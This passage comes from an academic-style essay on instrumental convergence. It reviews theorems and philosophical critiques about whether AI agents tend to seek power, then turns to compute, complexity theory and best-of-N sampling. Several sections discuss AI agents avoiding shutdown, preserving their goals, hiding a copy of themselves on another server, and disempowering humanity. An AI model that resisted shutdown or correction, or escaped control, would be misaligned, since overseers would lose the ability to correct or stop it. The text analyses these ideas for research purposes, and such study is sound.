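The appendix therefore also defines power relative to the policies an agent can actually find. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent facing this pair of states has power 1/2 while it acts at random, 3/4 once it has found the three easy outcomes, and 5/6 once it can reach all five. Its power increases only because it knows more about the same environment.

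### From optimal agents to trained ones

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the counting argument to agents that aren't optimal. Its subject is any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and makes a choice. Such a procedure is *retargetable* from outcomes A to outcomes B if, for every setting that leads it to A, n rearrangements of that setting lead it to B, with no overlap between them. At least n times as many rearrangements then lead to B as to A. In a small version of Pac-Man, the player can end up at a cherry, an apple or a ghost that kills him. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. The ghost has the highest value in two of them and a fruit has it in four, so a player who picks the highest-valued outcome survives in twice as many cases as he dies. The theorem also covers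 a simple learner that tries out actions, estimates their rewards and settles on the best, but not a procedure that makes the same choice whatever its setting.

The result depends on whether an agent's settings assign values to actions or to final outcomes. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five actions at the start, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Suppose that the player dies unless he climbs down. A procedure that assigns values to actions will choose one of the other four under most settings, and the player will die. A procedure that assigns values to final outcomes will usually climb down, because survival leads to many more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli regard the first kind of procedure as less worrying but also less useful. They speculate that better learning algorithms will be more retargetable over outcomes. The DQN algorithm never learned to leave the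 game's first room, so changing its reward could not redirect it to the treasure beyond. Go-Explore, which can explore the whole level, probably could be redirected.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) examines how much of this tendency remains after training. It defines the *training-compatible* goals as those for which the agent's actions were best in every state it visited during training. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" are both compatible. The trained agent then enters a new state, where it can shut down or carry on. It did not visit the states ahead during training, so swapping their rewards keeps the goal compatible. If a goal makes shutdown best, swapping the reward for shutdown with that of a state the agent can keep revisiting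 makes carrying on best. If there are n states the agent can keep revisiting, avoiding shutdown is best for at least n/(n+1) of the compatible goals. With three such states, that is at least three quarters.

A revisitable state counts only if the agent is patient enough to expect more than one discounted visit. With γ at 0.9, a state in which the agent can stay counts if it is at most 22 steps away, and with γ at 0.99 the limit is 459 steps. In this model the agent receives the shutdown reward only once, whereas in the two-room example it receives that reward at every step after it is turned off. This makes shutdown less attractive even before any states are counted. The proof also assumes that no state from training is reachable from the new one, and that the agent's goal is drawn uniformly from the compatible set. Under these assumptions, training leaves the agent's preferences over the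 new states as arbitrary as they were before. Krakovna and Kramar would like later work to relax these assumptions, among others, and how far they hold for real systems is an empirical question.

### Tarsney's four kinds of power

Tarsney models an agent that moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events. The agent assigns a utility to each final outcome, and its goal need not be a sum of rewards over states. A position's option set contains all the lotteries the agent can still bring about from there.

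A *random agent* maximises expected utility with a randomly drawn utility function. The distribution must treat all outcomes alike, so that swapping the utilities of two outcomes never makes a function more or less likely. It must also give every range of utility functions some chance of being drawn, and give probability zero to functions that assign all outcomes the same utility. If two positions are equally good, the agent picks one at random.

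Tarsney then distinguishes three degrees of instrumental convergence. A way of ranking positions is *weakly* convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions as the lower-ranked one, *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Each definition requires this to hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions. He examines four ways of ranking positions by power.

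| Relation | The more powerful position's option set | Degree of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | contains the other set and something more | Strict |
| Interiority | contains the other set, with room to spare in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | contains a relabelled copy of the other set and something more | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | contains a relabelled copy of the other set, with room to spare in every direction | Strict |

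Convergence is strict when one set of options includes another, because some goals favour the larger set and none favour the smaller one. If trade school took no time, a random agent would always choose it when the third career was best and would toss a coin otherwise. It would therefore choose trade school two thirds of the time. The convergence is not absolute because the agent sometimes loses nothing by choosing the smaller set, and the coin toss can then select it.

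*Interiority* removes the ties. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and an agent can pick any one of them and give it a probability of 0.5, leaving 0.25 for each of the others. With more compute, it could give its pick a probability of 0.6, leaving 0.2 for each of the others. If its utilities for the best, middle and worst outcomes are u₁, u₂ and u₃, the compute raises its expected utility by

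$$0.1\left(u_1 - \frac{u_2+u_3}{2}\right).$$

This is positive unless the agent is indifferent between all three outcomes, so almost every random agent wants the compute. The general proof works the same way. The larger set has room on every side of the agent's best lottery in the smaller set, so it contains a lottery that shifts a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The agent prefers that lottery, whatever its goal.

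The condition is demanding. The smaller set can't contain any lottery that makes an outcome certain or impossible, because such a lottery is already at the edge of what is possible. An agent that can already guarantee its favourite outcome has nothing to gain from more compute. Tarsney suggests that all-purpose resources such as money, energy and compute can expand an option set in this way, but admits this takes quite a bit of idealisation. The gain can also be tiny. An agent with utilities of 1, 0.99 and 0.99 gains only 0.001, and the proof leaves out whatever the compute costs.

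Both of these relations require one set to contain the other. Tarsney's *permuted inclusion* drops that requirement and, like the approach of Turner and colleagues, allows relabelling, but it gives a weaker result. In his example, one choice gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 to outcomes 1, 2 and 3. The second offers two lotteries, with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the single lottery into the first of the pair, so the second choice has more power. But an agent takes the first choice if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and the second if it has the opposite preference, and a random agent is equally likely to have either preference. The extra lottery appeals only to agents that would have taken the second choice anyway.

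*Permuted interiority* restores strict convergence, as a small example shows. Position P gives outcome 1 a probability of 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each. Position Q gives outcome 2 a probability of 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each, but also lets the agent move 0.05 of probability from any outcome to any other. An agent that wants only outcome 1 takes P, since P gives it 0.6 and Q gives it at most 0.25. An agent that wants only outcome 2 takes Q. An agent that wants only outcome 3 also takes Q, where it can get 0.25 instead of 0.2, so more of these agents choose Q than P. The flexibility decides the choice for agents that are indifferent between outcomes 1 and 2, while those that strongly favour outcome 1 still choose P, the less powerful position.

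### Why no ranking covers every choice

All four relations leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves that this is unavoidable, because his three conditions on the distribution of goals are enough to rule out any complete ranking of positions that is even weakly convergent.

The proof compares two positions, illustrated here with three outcomes. In the *removal* position, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. In the *boost* position, it can raise one outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving the other two with 1/5 each.

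An easily pleased agent assigns 1 to two outcomes and 0 to the third. In the removal position, it rules out the bad outcome and gets an expected utility of 1. In the boost position, its best choice is to boost one of the good outcomes, which gives 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5. A hard-to-please agent assigns 1 to one outcome and 0 to the other two. Removal gives it 1/2, because one bad outcome always remains. Boosting the outcome it wants gives it 3/5.

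| Agent | Removal | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Content with two of the three outcomes | 1 | 4/5 |
| Content with only one | 1/2 | 3/5 |

Most goals fall between these extremes. Suppose the best outcome is worth 1, the worst 0, and the middle one m. Removal then has an expected value of (1 + m)/2 and boosting has (3 + m)/5, so the agent prefers removal exactly when m is above 1/3. If utilities were independent uniform draws, m would exceed 1/3 for two thirds of agents, so a random agent would probably choose removal. But nothing in Tarsney's three conditions supports that distribution over one in which nearly all agents are hard to please, with m below 1/3, and that distribution would reverse the prediction.

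Relabelling a goal by swapping utilities between outcomes leaves m unchanged, so all relabellings of a given goal favour the same position. They all favour removal if the goal is easy to satisfy, and the boost if it is hard to satisfy. Turner and colleagues' definition of "most goals" requires a majority of relabellings whatever goal we start from, so neither position meets it.

A numerical measure of power would still rank the two. Tarsney considers one that averages, over every possible set of outcomes, the highest probability the agent can give that set. The removal position can give any single outcome a probability of 1/2 and any pair a probability of 1, while the boost position can give them 3/5 and 4/5. Averaged over all eight sets, including the empty set and the full set, removal scores about 0.69 and the boost scores 0.65. Removal therefore gives more power by this measure, but a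 hard-to-please agent would still choose the boost.

Agents with different goals want different kinds of power. An agent that likes most outcomes mainly wants protection against the few bad ones, while one that dislikes most outcomes wants to make its few favourites more likely. Predicting which of two positions an agent will seek can therefore require knowing how its goals came about, unless one position offers something close to absolute power, which would serve both agents.

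## The case that having options is not the same as reaching or pursuing goals

Tarsney's results predict which of two positions an agent would choose. The argument for catastrophe also requires that AI systems work towards the more powerful position, accept the sacrifices this involves, and go far enough to disempower people. Several philosophers accept most of the mathematics but deny that it supports these further claims.

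### Three claims of increasing strength

Thorstad splits the argument into successively stronger claims. The first two make up Bostrom's thesis. They are Goal Realization (things such as money or power would help with many goals) and Goal Pursuit (many agents would be likely to pursue those things). Thorstad then adds Catastrophic Goal Pursuit (a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things so far that, if the agents succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power in an existential catastrophe).

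Unlike Goal Realization, which concerns goals, Goal Pursuit concerns agents, and agents usually have several goals. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

A defender of Goal Realization can reply that the example leaves out part of what the agent wants. In Tarsney's framework, a utility function covers everything the agent cares about, including its scruples. If the robbery offends those scruples more than the money helps, it lowers expected utility, so the agent won't do it, and its action still matches what best serves its goal. But this reply makes Goal Realization harder to establish. The defender now has to show that getting the money, with everything it involves, serves all that the agent cares about, not just that money helps with chess or paperclips.

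Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds a claim about how far agents pursue their goals. Most people want a salary, few would rob a bank, and almost nobody tries to take control of the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people would dislike ruling the world, not only because they expect to fail.

The usual informal argument for the strongest claim is that AI systems will be misaligned, meaning they will have goals people don't want them to have. He replies that a little misalignment isn't enough. A system that values people drinking green tea slightly too much is misaligned but hardly a threat. He describes two forms that might be serious enough. In *catastrophic underweighting*, the agent gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. In *rapid swamping*, the agent can gain so much of something else it values that the gain outweighs that harm. Swamping can happen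 even if the agent cares about the harm, as with the agent in the Bit Universe that places some value on region *h* but burns it anyway.

### Resisting shutdown and seeking power

Turner and colleagues' theorems bear most directly on shutdown, and Thorstad objects that they therefore support the wrong premise. He states the claim they support as *Shutdown Avoidance*: an AI agent whose goals would, if achieved, disempower humanity is likely to resist being shut down. This claim is a good answer to someone who says we could simply switch off a dangerous system, but it assumes that the system has dangerous goals, which Catastrophic Goal Pursuit was meant to establish. Thorstad calls this substitution *premise shifting*.

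In his 2024 paper, Thorstad makes the same complaint about the later theorems. Turner and Tadepalli's theorems and Krakovna and Kramar's concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but not seeking power. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems concern trade-offs between regions. They could support a catastrophic conclusion if an agent cared little enough about the region where people live, but that conclusion would then depend mostly on the agent's values.

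Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad considers two ways to get from the theorems to that conclusion. The first is that an agent that wants to keep its options open will take as many resources as it can, both to use them and to stop people from closing off its options. He answers that people also value keeping their options open, which doesn't imply that they would cause a catastrophe to do so. The second is that the theorems are already about power. But "power" in the theorems means being well placed to achieve one's own goals, which an agent that wants to save the whales or benefit humanity would also seek.

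His version of Shutdown Avoidance is narrower than the result it is based on. The theorem about shutdown covers most goals, including harmless ones. A system that resists shutdown so it can finish a harmless job is already in conflict with its operators, so the result matters even if no one has shown that the system is dangerous. But the result doesn't indicate how the system would resist. It could keep running by hiding a copy of itself on another server or by disabling everyone who could reach the switch, and only the second would be a catastrophe.

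### Power that is useful by definition

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that some definitions of power make it useful automatically. If power is the ability to pursue your ends effectively and with no downside, then more power is useful whatever your ends are, because an ability with no downside can't make you worse off. By the same reasoning, the ability to dance the Macarena is useful if it has no downside, and so are birthday candles, but nobody concludes that superintelligent machines will pursue either. Power in this sense also depends on the agent's ends, so if we don't know them, we can't tell what would count as power for that agent, or whether its gaining power would leave people with less.

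Defining power as having more options avoids this problem, but Gallow doubts that power, so defined, is always useful, because choosing among more options takes more effort and having them may make others resentful.

In reply to the charge of emptiness, Tarsney says that he defines power by comparing sets of lotteries, without reference to the agent's ends. He therefore has to prove that an agent with random ends would tend to prefer the larger set, though the proof is short. He gives two reasons why such results matter. First, an agent that strictly prefers the larger set will give something up or run some risk to get it. In the earlier example, extra compute raised the highest probability an agent could give its favourite outcome from 0.5 to 0.6. To get the compute, an agent that wants only that outcome would accept any risk below one in six of getting nothing. Second, the general results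 support more specific claims about survival, information and resources.

This answers the charge that the claim is empty, but it leaves open how much an agent would give up for power.

### Useful things that are not worth pursuing

Gallow's second objection, which applies however we define power, is that an agent won't necessarily seek power even if having it would help. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because getting the money would take time he values more, and he would probably fail. He also imagines an AI agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It has no need to improve its own cognition, develop advanced technology or hoard resources, and doing any of these would delay the milk.

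He thinks the word "incentive" hides this difference. When people say that an AI system will have an incentive to gain resources, they may mean that having the resources would help it, or that it would be rational for it to pursue them. It is easier to argue that having them would help, but predicting the system's behaviour requires the claim that pursuing them is rational.

Some defenders reply that a superintelligent agent could acquire resources with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes that the drawbacks are small is assuming something about the agent's desires. This is a good answer when the agent intrinsically dislikes something about acquiring resources, such as accumulating money, but it is less convincing when the drawback is delay. If the milk agent could earn the price of a faster van in a second, the detour might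 get the milk to you sooner. How often a detour is worthwhile therefore depends on the agent's abilities and situation as well as its desires.

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin argues that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it is for an action to *promote* a goal. He examines two kinds from the philosophical literature. On probabilistic accounts, an action promotes a goal by making the agent more likely to achieve it. On fit-based accounts, an action promotes a goal by improving the expected match between what the agent wants and how the world turns out. Sharadin argues that neither kind supports dangerous instrumental convergence.

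Sharadin and Dellsén proposed an earlier fit-based account in *Promotion as Contrastive Increase in Expected Fit*. They measure expected fit as a weighted sum of the fit between desire and world across all possible outcomes. On their view, an action promotes a desire only in contrast with some other action. For example, the milk agent's earning money for a van promotes the delivery compared with standing still, but may not compared with setting off for the store at once.

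### What an agent with random desires would choose

Gallow also tests the claim about pursuit directly, by working out what an agent with random desires would do. He considers all the *worlds*, or complete ways things could turn out, and gives each a number for how well it satisfies the agent's desires. He represents our ignorance of those desires with three conditions. First, we expect every world to satisfy them equally well. Second, a world is as likely to exceed that expectation by a given amount as to fall short by the same amount. Third, we learn nothing about how much the agent likes some worlds by learning how much it likes others.

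Therefore, given any two acts with different expected consequences, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. This doesn't contradict Tarsney's results, because each of these acts leads to a single lottery over worlds, whereas Tarsney compares positions from which the agent can still choose among several lotteries. Gallow finds three biases when there are three or more acts or when decisions take place in stages.

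The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. It requires the stronger assumption that the values of all worlds are independent draws from the same normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The spread of an act's possible expected utilities is then proportional to

$$\lVert P_A\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2},$$

where P_A(W) is the probability of world W if the agent chooses act A. Suppose one act leads to a single world for certain, another to either of two equally likely worlds, and another to any of four. Their spreads are in the proportions 1, 0.71 and 0.5. The certain act's expected utility is a single draw, so it is more often very high or very low, while averaging pulls the other two towards the middle. The three acts are best about 38%, 33% and 29% of the time, which are also the figures that Gallow gives in his own illustration. The certain act is also the most likely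 to be the worst.

The second bias is towards keeping present desires. Suppose an agent will later choose between *a* and *b*, and changing its desires would make it choose *a*. If it keeps its desires, it gets whichever option it now prefers. If it changes them, it gets *a* with changed desires, whether or not it now wants that outcome. Suppose also that the values it now assigns to the three possible outcomes (*a* with its desires kept, *b* with its desires kept, and *a* with its desires changed) are drawn independently from the same distribution. The better of the first two then beats the third two times in three. There are exceptions, such as an agent whose only desire is to press a button that will change its desires, since it can satisfy that desire only by giving it up.

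Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), deny that instrumental rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to any goal it has. Their argument is about what rationality requires, whereas Gallow's result is about an agent that ranks complete worlds by its present desires. Such an agent can still prefer a future in which it keeps those desires.

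The third is towards choices that leave more choices for later. Suppose an agent is offered a different prize each day for five days, and the game ends when it takes one. If the prizes' values are drawn independently from the same distribution, the first prize is the best one time in five, so the agent passes it up four times in five.

None of these is a bias towards gathering resources. An agent that improves its own cognition may even leave more to chance, since it can't predict what it will choose afterwards. A bias towards later choices is also different from a bias towards survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. With a limit of ten rounds, there are eleven plans, and ten of them begin with a round of roulette. An agent that is equally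 likely to adopt any plan will therefore probably play, because playing leads to more possible choices, even though the agent may die before it reaches them.

He is equally cautious about what the biases imply for people. Humans might threaten an agent's future choices, but other agents also create decisions for it to make, so a world without humans might contain fewer choices. Even if a bias makes an act more likely, the act may still be improbable. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to pick either.

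Gallow's negative conclusion is also limited. He finds that for most of the items on Bostrom's list, there are decisions in which an agent with random desires is no more likely than not to pursue them, but this doesn't show that such decisions are typical. He knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to all the decisions an agent might face, so his results can't show how often resources would be worth pursuing in practice.

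Gallow's model also differs from those of Benson-Tilsen and Soares and of Turner and colleagues in what counts as an outcome. In most of his results, a world includes the choice the agent made, and the agent may care about that choice. A traveller who carries taxi money and never spends it is then in a different world from one who never had the money. Because no option with the resource is identical to any option without it, neither option set contains the other, and the inclusion proof doesn't apply. Gallow thinks this is the right way to describe real decisions. He doesn't want to rule out in advance that an agent that wants to calculate digits of π might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to seize resources.

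Tarsney acknowledges that an agent might be averse to seeking power. A strong enough aversion could outweigh any advantage, so no goal is absolutely convergent. But if we know nothing about the agent, it seems no more likely to be averse to seeking power than attracted to it. He suggests that the two possibilities may balance out and leave agents more likely than not to choose power, though he doesn't prove this.

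### Improving technology first

In a GreaterWrong discussion of a draft of Gallow's paper, a reader objected that his models contain nothing like the acts on Bostrom's list. Technology and resources are valuable because they put an agent in a better position later. The reader proposed a world described by 1,000 numbers that change over a million time steps, and an agent with a random utility function over the whole sequence. The agent can make small changes to the numbers straight away, or first acquire technology and resources that make its later changes more effective. The reader expected most such agents to acquire the technology and resources first.

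Gallow answered that he had no idea which of two opposing effects would be stronger. If improving technology opens up more choices, more plans begin with it, which favours it. But those plans are also less predictable, which counts against it.

The reader then changed the example to remove both biases. In the new version, nothing happens by chance, and the agent has the same number of available actions whether or not it improves its technology. Better technology only increases the size of each edit, from 0.01 to 0.1. Gallow had proved that any two complete sequences of actions are equally likely to be preferred, but the reader pointed out that the best sequence might still almost always begin with improving technology.

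A smaller version shows how both can be true. An agent has three steps in which to turn a dial that starts at 0. On the first step it can turn the dial up or down by 0.01, or improve its technology. On each later step it can turn the dial up or down, by 0.1 if it has improved its technology and by 0.01 if it hasn't. Suppose it is equally likely to want the dial as high or as low as possible.

| Sequence | Final position |
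|---|---|
| improve, up, up | 0.20 |
| up, up, up | 0.03 |
| down, down, down | −0.03 |
| improve, down, down | −0.20 |

An agent that wants a high position prefers "improve, up, up" to "up, up, up", and one that wants a low position has the opposite preference. Neither sequence is better overall, but both agents do best by improving their technology first.

Gallow did not reply to this version in the thread. This version shows how much depends on his assumption that learning the value of some worlds tells us nothing about others. The dial has twelve possible sequences, four for each first step. If the agent gave every sequence an independent random value from the same distribution, each first step would be best one third of the time, and technology would have no advantage. Technology has an advantage in the table because both agents value similar positions similarly. Other readers on GreaterWrong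 objected to the independence assumption for this reason, and goals that people can describe usually treat similar outcomes alike. But then the case for technology depends on an assumption about what goals tend to be like, so it no longer starts from complete ignorance of them.

### Why counting options misleads

Counting options also gives the wrong answer for the dial. Without better technology, the agent can finish at four positions: −0.03, −0.01, 0.01 and 0.03. With it, the agent can finish at only three: −0.2, 0 and 0.2. The technology is useful despite reducing the number of final positions, because the remaining ones are further apart.

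Thorstad makes a similar point about Turner and colleagues' theorems with a different example. He replaces the single shutdown state in their two-room environment with *Dreamland*, a network of states in which the agent can move from any state to any other in one step but can never leave the network. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. With three or more states, Dreamland contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do in either room. The theorem that favours the right-hand room over the left then implies that, for most goals, entering Dreamland is at least as likely to be optimal as entering either room.

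Adding states strengthens the effect. Suppose Dreamland has 96 states and a very patient agent wants to be in one particular state as much as possible. Outside Dreamland, only L1, L2, R1 and R2 matter in the long run. Of the 100 goals that make a difference, 96 favour Dreamland.

If a defender accepts this result, designers can easily make AI systems safe by giving them a Dreamland to enter. The threat would then be easy to fix, so Thorstad says it would not be *durable*. If the defender instead says that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much the same and value them similarly, then the number of states in Dreamland doesn't matter, but the theorem about shutdown also relied on the number of states.

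Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second answer. A defender could add that states of the outside world differ in ways that matter to many goals, while one round of counting sheep is much like another. That is plausible, but it is a judgement about what agents are likely to care about and doesn't follow from the theorem. Turner and colleagues' numerical measure of power depends on the same judgement. If nine dream states have independent values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent in Dreamland has power 9/10, compared with 2/3 for an agent in the right-hand room. If the agent values all nine alike, its power in Dreamland falls to 1/2, the same as when it is switched off.

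Economists ran into this problem when they tried to measure freedom of choice. Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three conditions for ranking sets of options:

- Any two sets with only one option each offer equal freedom.
- Two different options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they rank against each other.

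They proved that the only transitive ranking that meets all three conditions ranks sets by how many options they contain. An example with four options, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, shows why. The sets {a} and {c} offer equal freedom, so after *b* is added to both, {a, b} and {b, c} also offer equal freedom. Similarly, {b} and {d} offer equal freedom, so after *c* is added to both, {b, c} and {c, d} do too. By transitivity, {a, b} and {c, d} offer equal freedom, whatever the options are.

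Pattanaik and Xu found this result unsatisfactory. By their first condition, a traveller who can take only a train has as much freedom as one who can take only a red car. If both can also take a blue car, the third condition implies that they still have equal freedom. But a train and a blue car seem to offer more choice than two cars that differ only in colour, and the dream states resemble the two cars.

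Amartya Sen, in *Welfare, Preference and Freedom* (1991), objected that counting options also ignores how good they are. Three options that a person has reason to value offer her more freedom than three that she thinks are dreadful. Pattanaik and Xu's *On Preference and Freedom* (1998) explores one reply, which is to count only the options that a reasonable person might rank best in the set.

Turner and colleagues use a similar filter, leaving out options that are not the best for any goal. But they allow every possible goal, and each way of counting sheep is the best option for some goal. A stricter filter would remove most of the dream states, but only if we already knew something about which goals AI systems are likely to have.

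Measuring freedom by the number of options a reasonable person might choose also implies, oddly, that adding a better option can reduce freedom. Suppose a traveller can take a slow bus or a slow tram to the airport, and reasonable people differ about which is better. If someone then offers her a free taxi that every reasonable person would prefer to both, the count falls from two to one, even though she can now get there sooner.

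## Whether more compute lets an agent do more

Money and compute help an agent in different ways. Money for a taxi lets a traveller make a journey she otherwise couldn't, while a faster computer mostly helps her work out which of the journeys already open to her is best. Whether the computer adds to her options depends on whether we count all the options she has or only those she can find.

### Options an agent has and options it can find

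Suppose the code to a safe is the smaller of the two prime factors of a 200-digit number printed on its door. Typing the right digits takes no more strength or skill than typing the wrong ones, so the option of unlocking the safe is *physically open* to anyone who can reach the keypad. But it is not *findable* for someone with only pencil and paper, because she can't factor the number in a lifetime. A large enough computer makes the option findable without changing what she can physically do.

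An ideal optimiser would gain nothing from the computer. It already knows everything that follows from what it knows, so it would read the number and type the code. If the code were a string of random digits instead, both the ideal optimiser and the person with the computer would be stuck, because they would lack information that no amount of calculation could supply. Extra thinking therefore helps only a bounded agent, and only with what it could in principle work out from what it already knows.

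The theorems about cheap lunches have limited application to compute, because the agent in that model picks the best feasible strategy without having to search for it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge this, suggesting that an incentive to acquire computing power may exist only for bounded agents, which they leave to future work. The closest their model comes to such an agent is one that can act effectively only once every hundred turns until it gets a certain resource, and more often after that. They call this somewhat ad hoc.

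When more compute lets an agent act more often in a limited time, it adds to the options physically open to the agent. Real computers can also do this, as when a faster processor lets a robot catch a falling vase or the owner of a data centre rents it out. But the usual argument that AI systems would want compute is that it would help them think, and thinking changes only which of the open options they can find.

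### What complexity theory guarantees

Complexity theory studies how much time and memory solving a problem takes. Its standard model of a computer is the Turing machine, an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a fixed program. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that such a machine can solve strictly more problems when given enough extra time, a result called the *time hierarchy theorem*.

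For any suitable time limit f(n), where n is the length of the input, there is a yes/no problem that a machine can solve within a constant multiple of f(n) log f(n) steps, but that no machine can solve in a time that grows more slowly than f(n). For example, some problems are solvable in n² steps but not in n, and others in n⁵⁰⁰⁰ steps but not in n⁴⁹⁹⁹.

The proof is about predicting whether a program will answer "yes" within a time limit. Suppose some predictor could always do this in much less time than the limit. We could then write a program that runs the predictor on the program's own code and gives the opposite answer, still within the limit. The prediction about that program would be wrong, so no method that works for every program can be much faster than running the program.

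The time hierarchy theorem requires the time limit to be *time-constructible*, which means roughly that a machine can work out the limit without exceeding it, and so can use it as a clock. Familiar limits such as n² and 2ⁿ qualify. The increase in time must also be large enough. On a Turing machine, doubling a limit that is well above n doesn't make any more problems solvable, because a machine with a larger alphabet can do several of the old steps at once. On models closer to an ordinary computer, multiplying the limit by a large enough constant does make more problems solvable.

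Finally, the theorem concerns the hardest inputs of every length, but an agent only ever faces a finite list of questions, and a program with the answers built in can handle any such list quickly. The theorem shows that more time strictly enlarges the set of solvable problems. It does not show that the agent's own problem is among those added, so the extra time may be useless to the agent.

Boris Trakhtenbrot and Allan Borodin independently proved the *gap theorem*, which seems to point the other way. For any computable rule for increasing a time limit, such as replacing t with 2ᵗ, there is some time limit for which the increase adds no solvable problems. We can construct such a limit one input length at a time, using a finite list of programs for each length. We set the limit to a value t such that no program on the list finishes between t and the increased limit on any input of that length.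 Such a t exists because each program finishes at most once on each input, so there are only finitely many finishing times to avoid. The list grows with the input length, so every program eventually appears on it.

The two theorems are consistent because the limits in the gap theorem are not time-constructible. Such limits are also too strange to come up in practice. The gap theorem refutes the general claim that a big enough increase in time always makes more problems solvable, but it is no reason to expect that real increases in compute will be wasted.

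No amount of compute can solve some problems. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. More compute still helps with part of this problem, because running programs for longer reveals more of the ones that stop. But a program still running after a trillion steps might stop on the next one, so waiting can't establish that it will run forever.

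### How much the next doubling adds

Suppose an agent has to find the right setting for a row of yes/no variables, and can only do so by trying combinations one at a time. With 10¹² checks it can try every combination of 39 variables, since 2³⁹ is about 5.5 × 10¹¹. Doubling the number of checks lets it handle one more variable, and multiplying it by a thousand lets it handle ten more.

Other tasks scale better:

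| Steps needed for a task of size n | Largest n with 10¹² steps | Largest n with 2 × 10¹² steps |
|---|---|---|
| n | 1,000,000,000,000 | 2,000,000,000,000 |
| n² | 1,000,000 | 1,414,213 |
| 2ⁿ | 39 | 40 |

A better method can therefore help far more than better hardware. If the agent found a way to solve the last task in n² steps, the same computer could handle sizes up to a million instead of 39. For many important problems, though, nobody knows a method that avoids exponential growth on the hardest cases.

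More compute brings diminishing returns in the size of problem an agent can solve, but the agent's gains may not diminish in the same way. Suppose the agent faces one problem with 50 binary variables and a single right combination. A budget of 10¹² checks covers about 0.09% of the combinations, and twice the budget covers about 0.18%, so the second trillion checks adds as much to the agent's chance of success as the first. How much an agent would want more compute therefore depends on which problem it is trying to solve and how close it already is to solving it.

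### When to stop thinking

In the discussion so far, more compute has at worst been useless. But it can do harm if thinking itself has drawbacks, and those drawbacks are one of Gallow's reasons for doubting that more options are always better.

Suppose an agent can examine up to 50 options, whose values are independent uniform draws between 0 and 1, and each examination reduces its payoff by 0.01. If it examines k options and takes the best, its expected payoff is k/(k + 1) − 0.01k. Examining nine options gives 0.81, but examining all 50 gives 0.48, slightly less than the 0.49 it would get from examining one and taking it.

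The agent can do better still by examining options one at a time and taking the first worth more than about 0.86. It will usually stop after a handful of options and end up with about 0.86 on average, after subtracting the value it loses by searching. The economist Herbert Simon called this kind of rule *satisficing*, which means searching until you find something that meets a preset standard. Having more options doesn't hurt an agent that follows such a rule, because it rarely examines them all.

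AI researchers generalised this idea in the 1980s. *Reflection and action under scarce resources* (1989), which Eric Horvitz co-wrote, defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the agent's decision minus what the agent loses by computing, provided that the gain and loss are additive. The agent should keep computing as long as some further computation has positive value.

Working out this value also takes thought. *Principles of metareasoning* (Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, 1991), a standard reference on the subject, uses a shortcut that compares acting now only with acting after one more step of reasoning. The shortcut works well when each step helps less than the one before, but it fails on the safe, where a partial calculation may reveal nothing about the code. Each step looks worthless, so the agent never starts, even if the whole calculation would be worth the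 time.

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) explain the problems with three standards of rationality for an agent that needs time to think. A *perfectly rational* agent maximises expected utility at every instant, which is impossible in any non-trivial environment because choosing takes time. A *calculatively rational* agent eventually works out what it should have done when it began, so a chess program of this kind finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. An agent with *metalevel rationality* chooses the best combination of thinking and acting, but choosing what to think about is often harder than the original problem.

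They propose *bounded optimality* instead. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the best program for its machine and its environment, even if some of its choices aren't the best ones. The designer does the optimising in advance, so the agent needn't spend time on it.

### Searching with a flawed score

Unlike the agent with the menu, many systems can't tell how good each option is and have to rely on an imperfect score. One example is *best-of-N*, a method often used with language models, the systems behind chatbots. The model writes N answers to the same question, a second model called a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer.

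Suppose one answer in five is right and gets a high score, one in a thousand is wrong but gets an even higher score, and the rest are wrong and score badly. The system succeeds if the N answers include at least one right answer and no high-scoring wrong ones. The probability of this is 0.999ᴺ − 0.799ᴺ.

| Answers sampled | Chance of returning a right answer |
|---|---|
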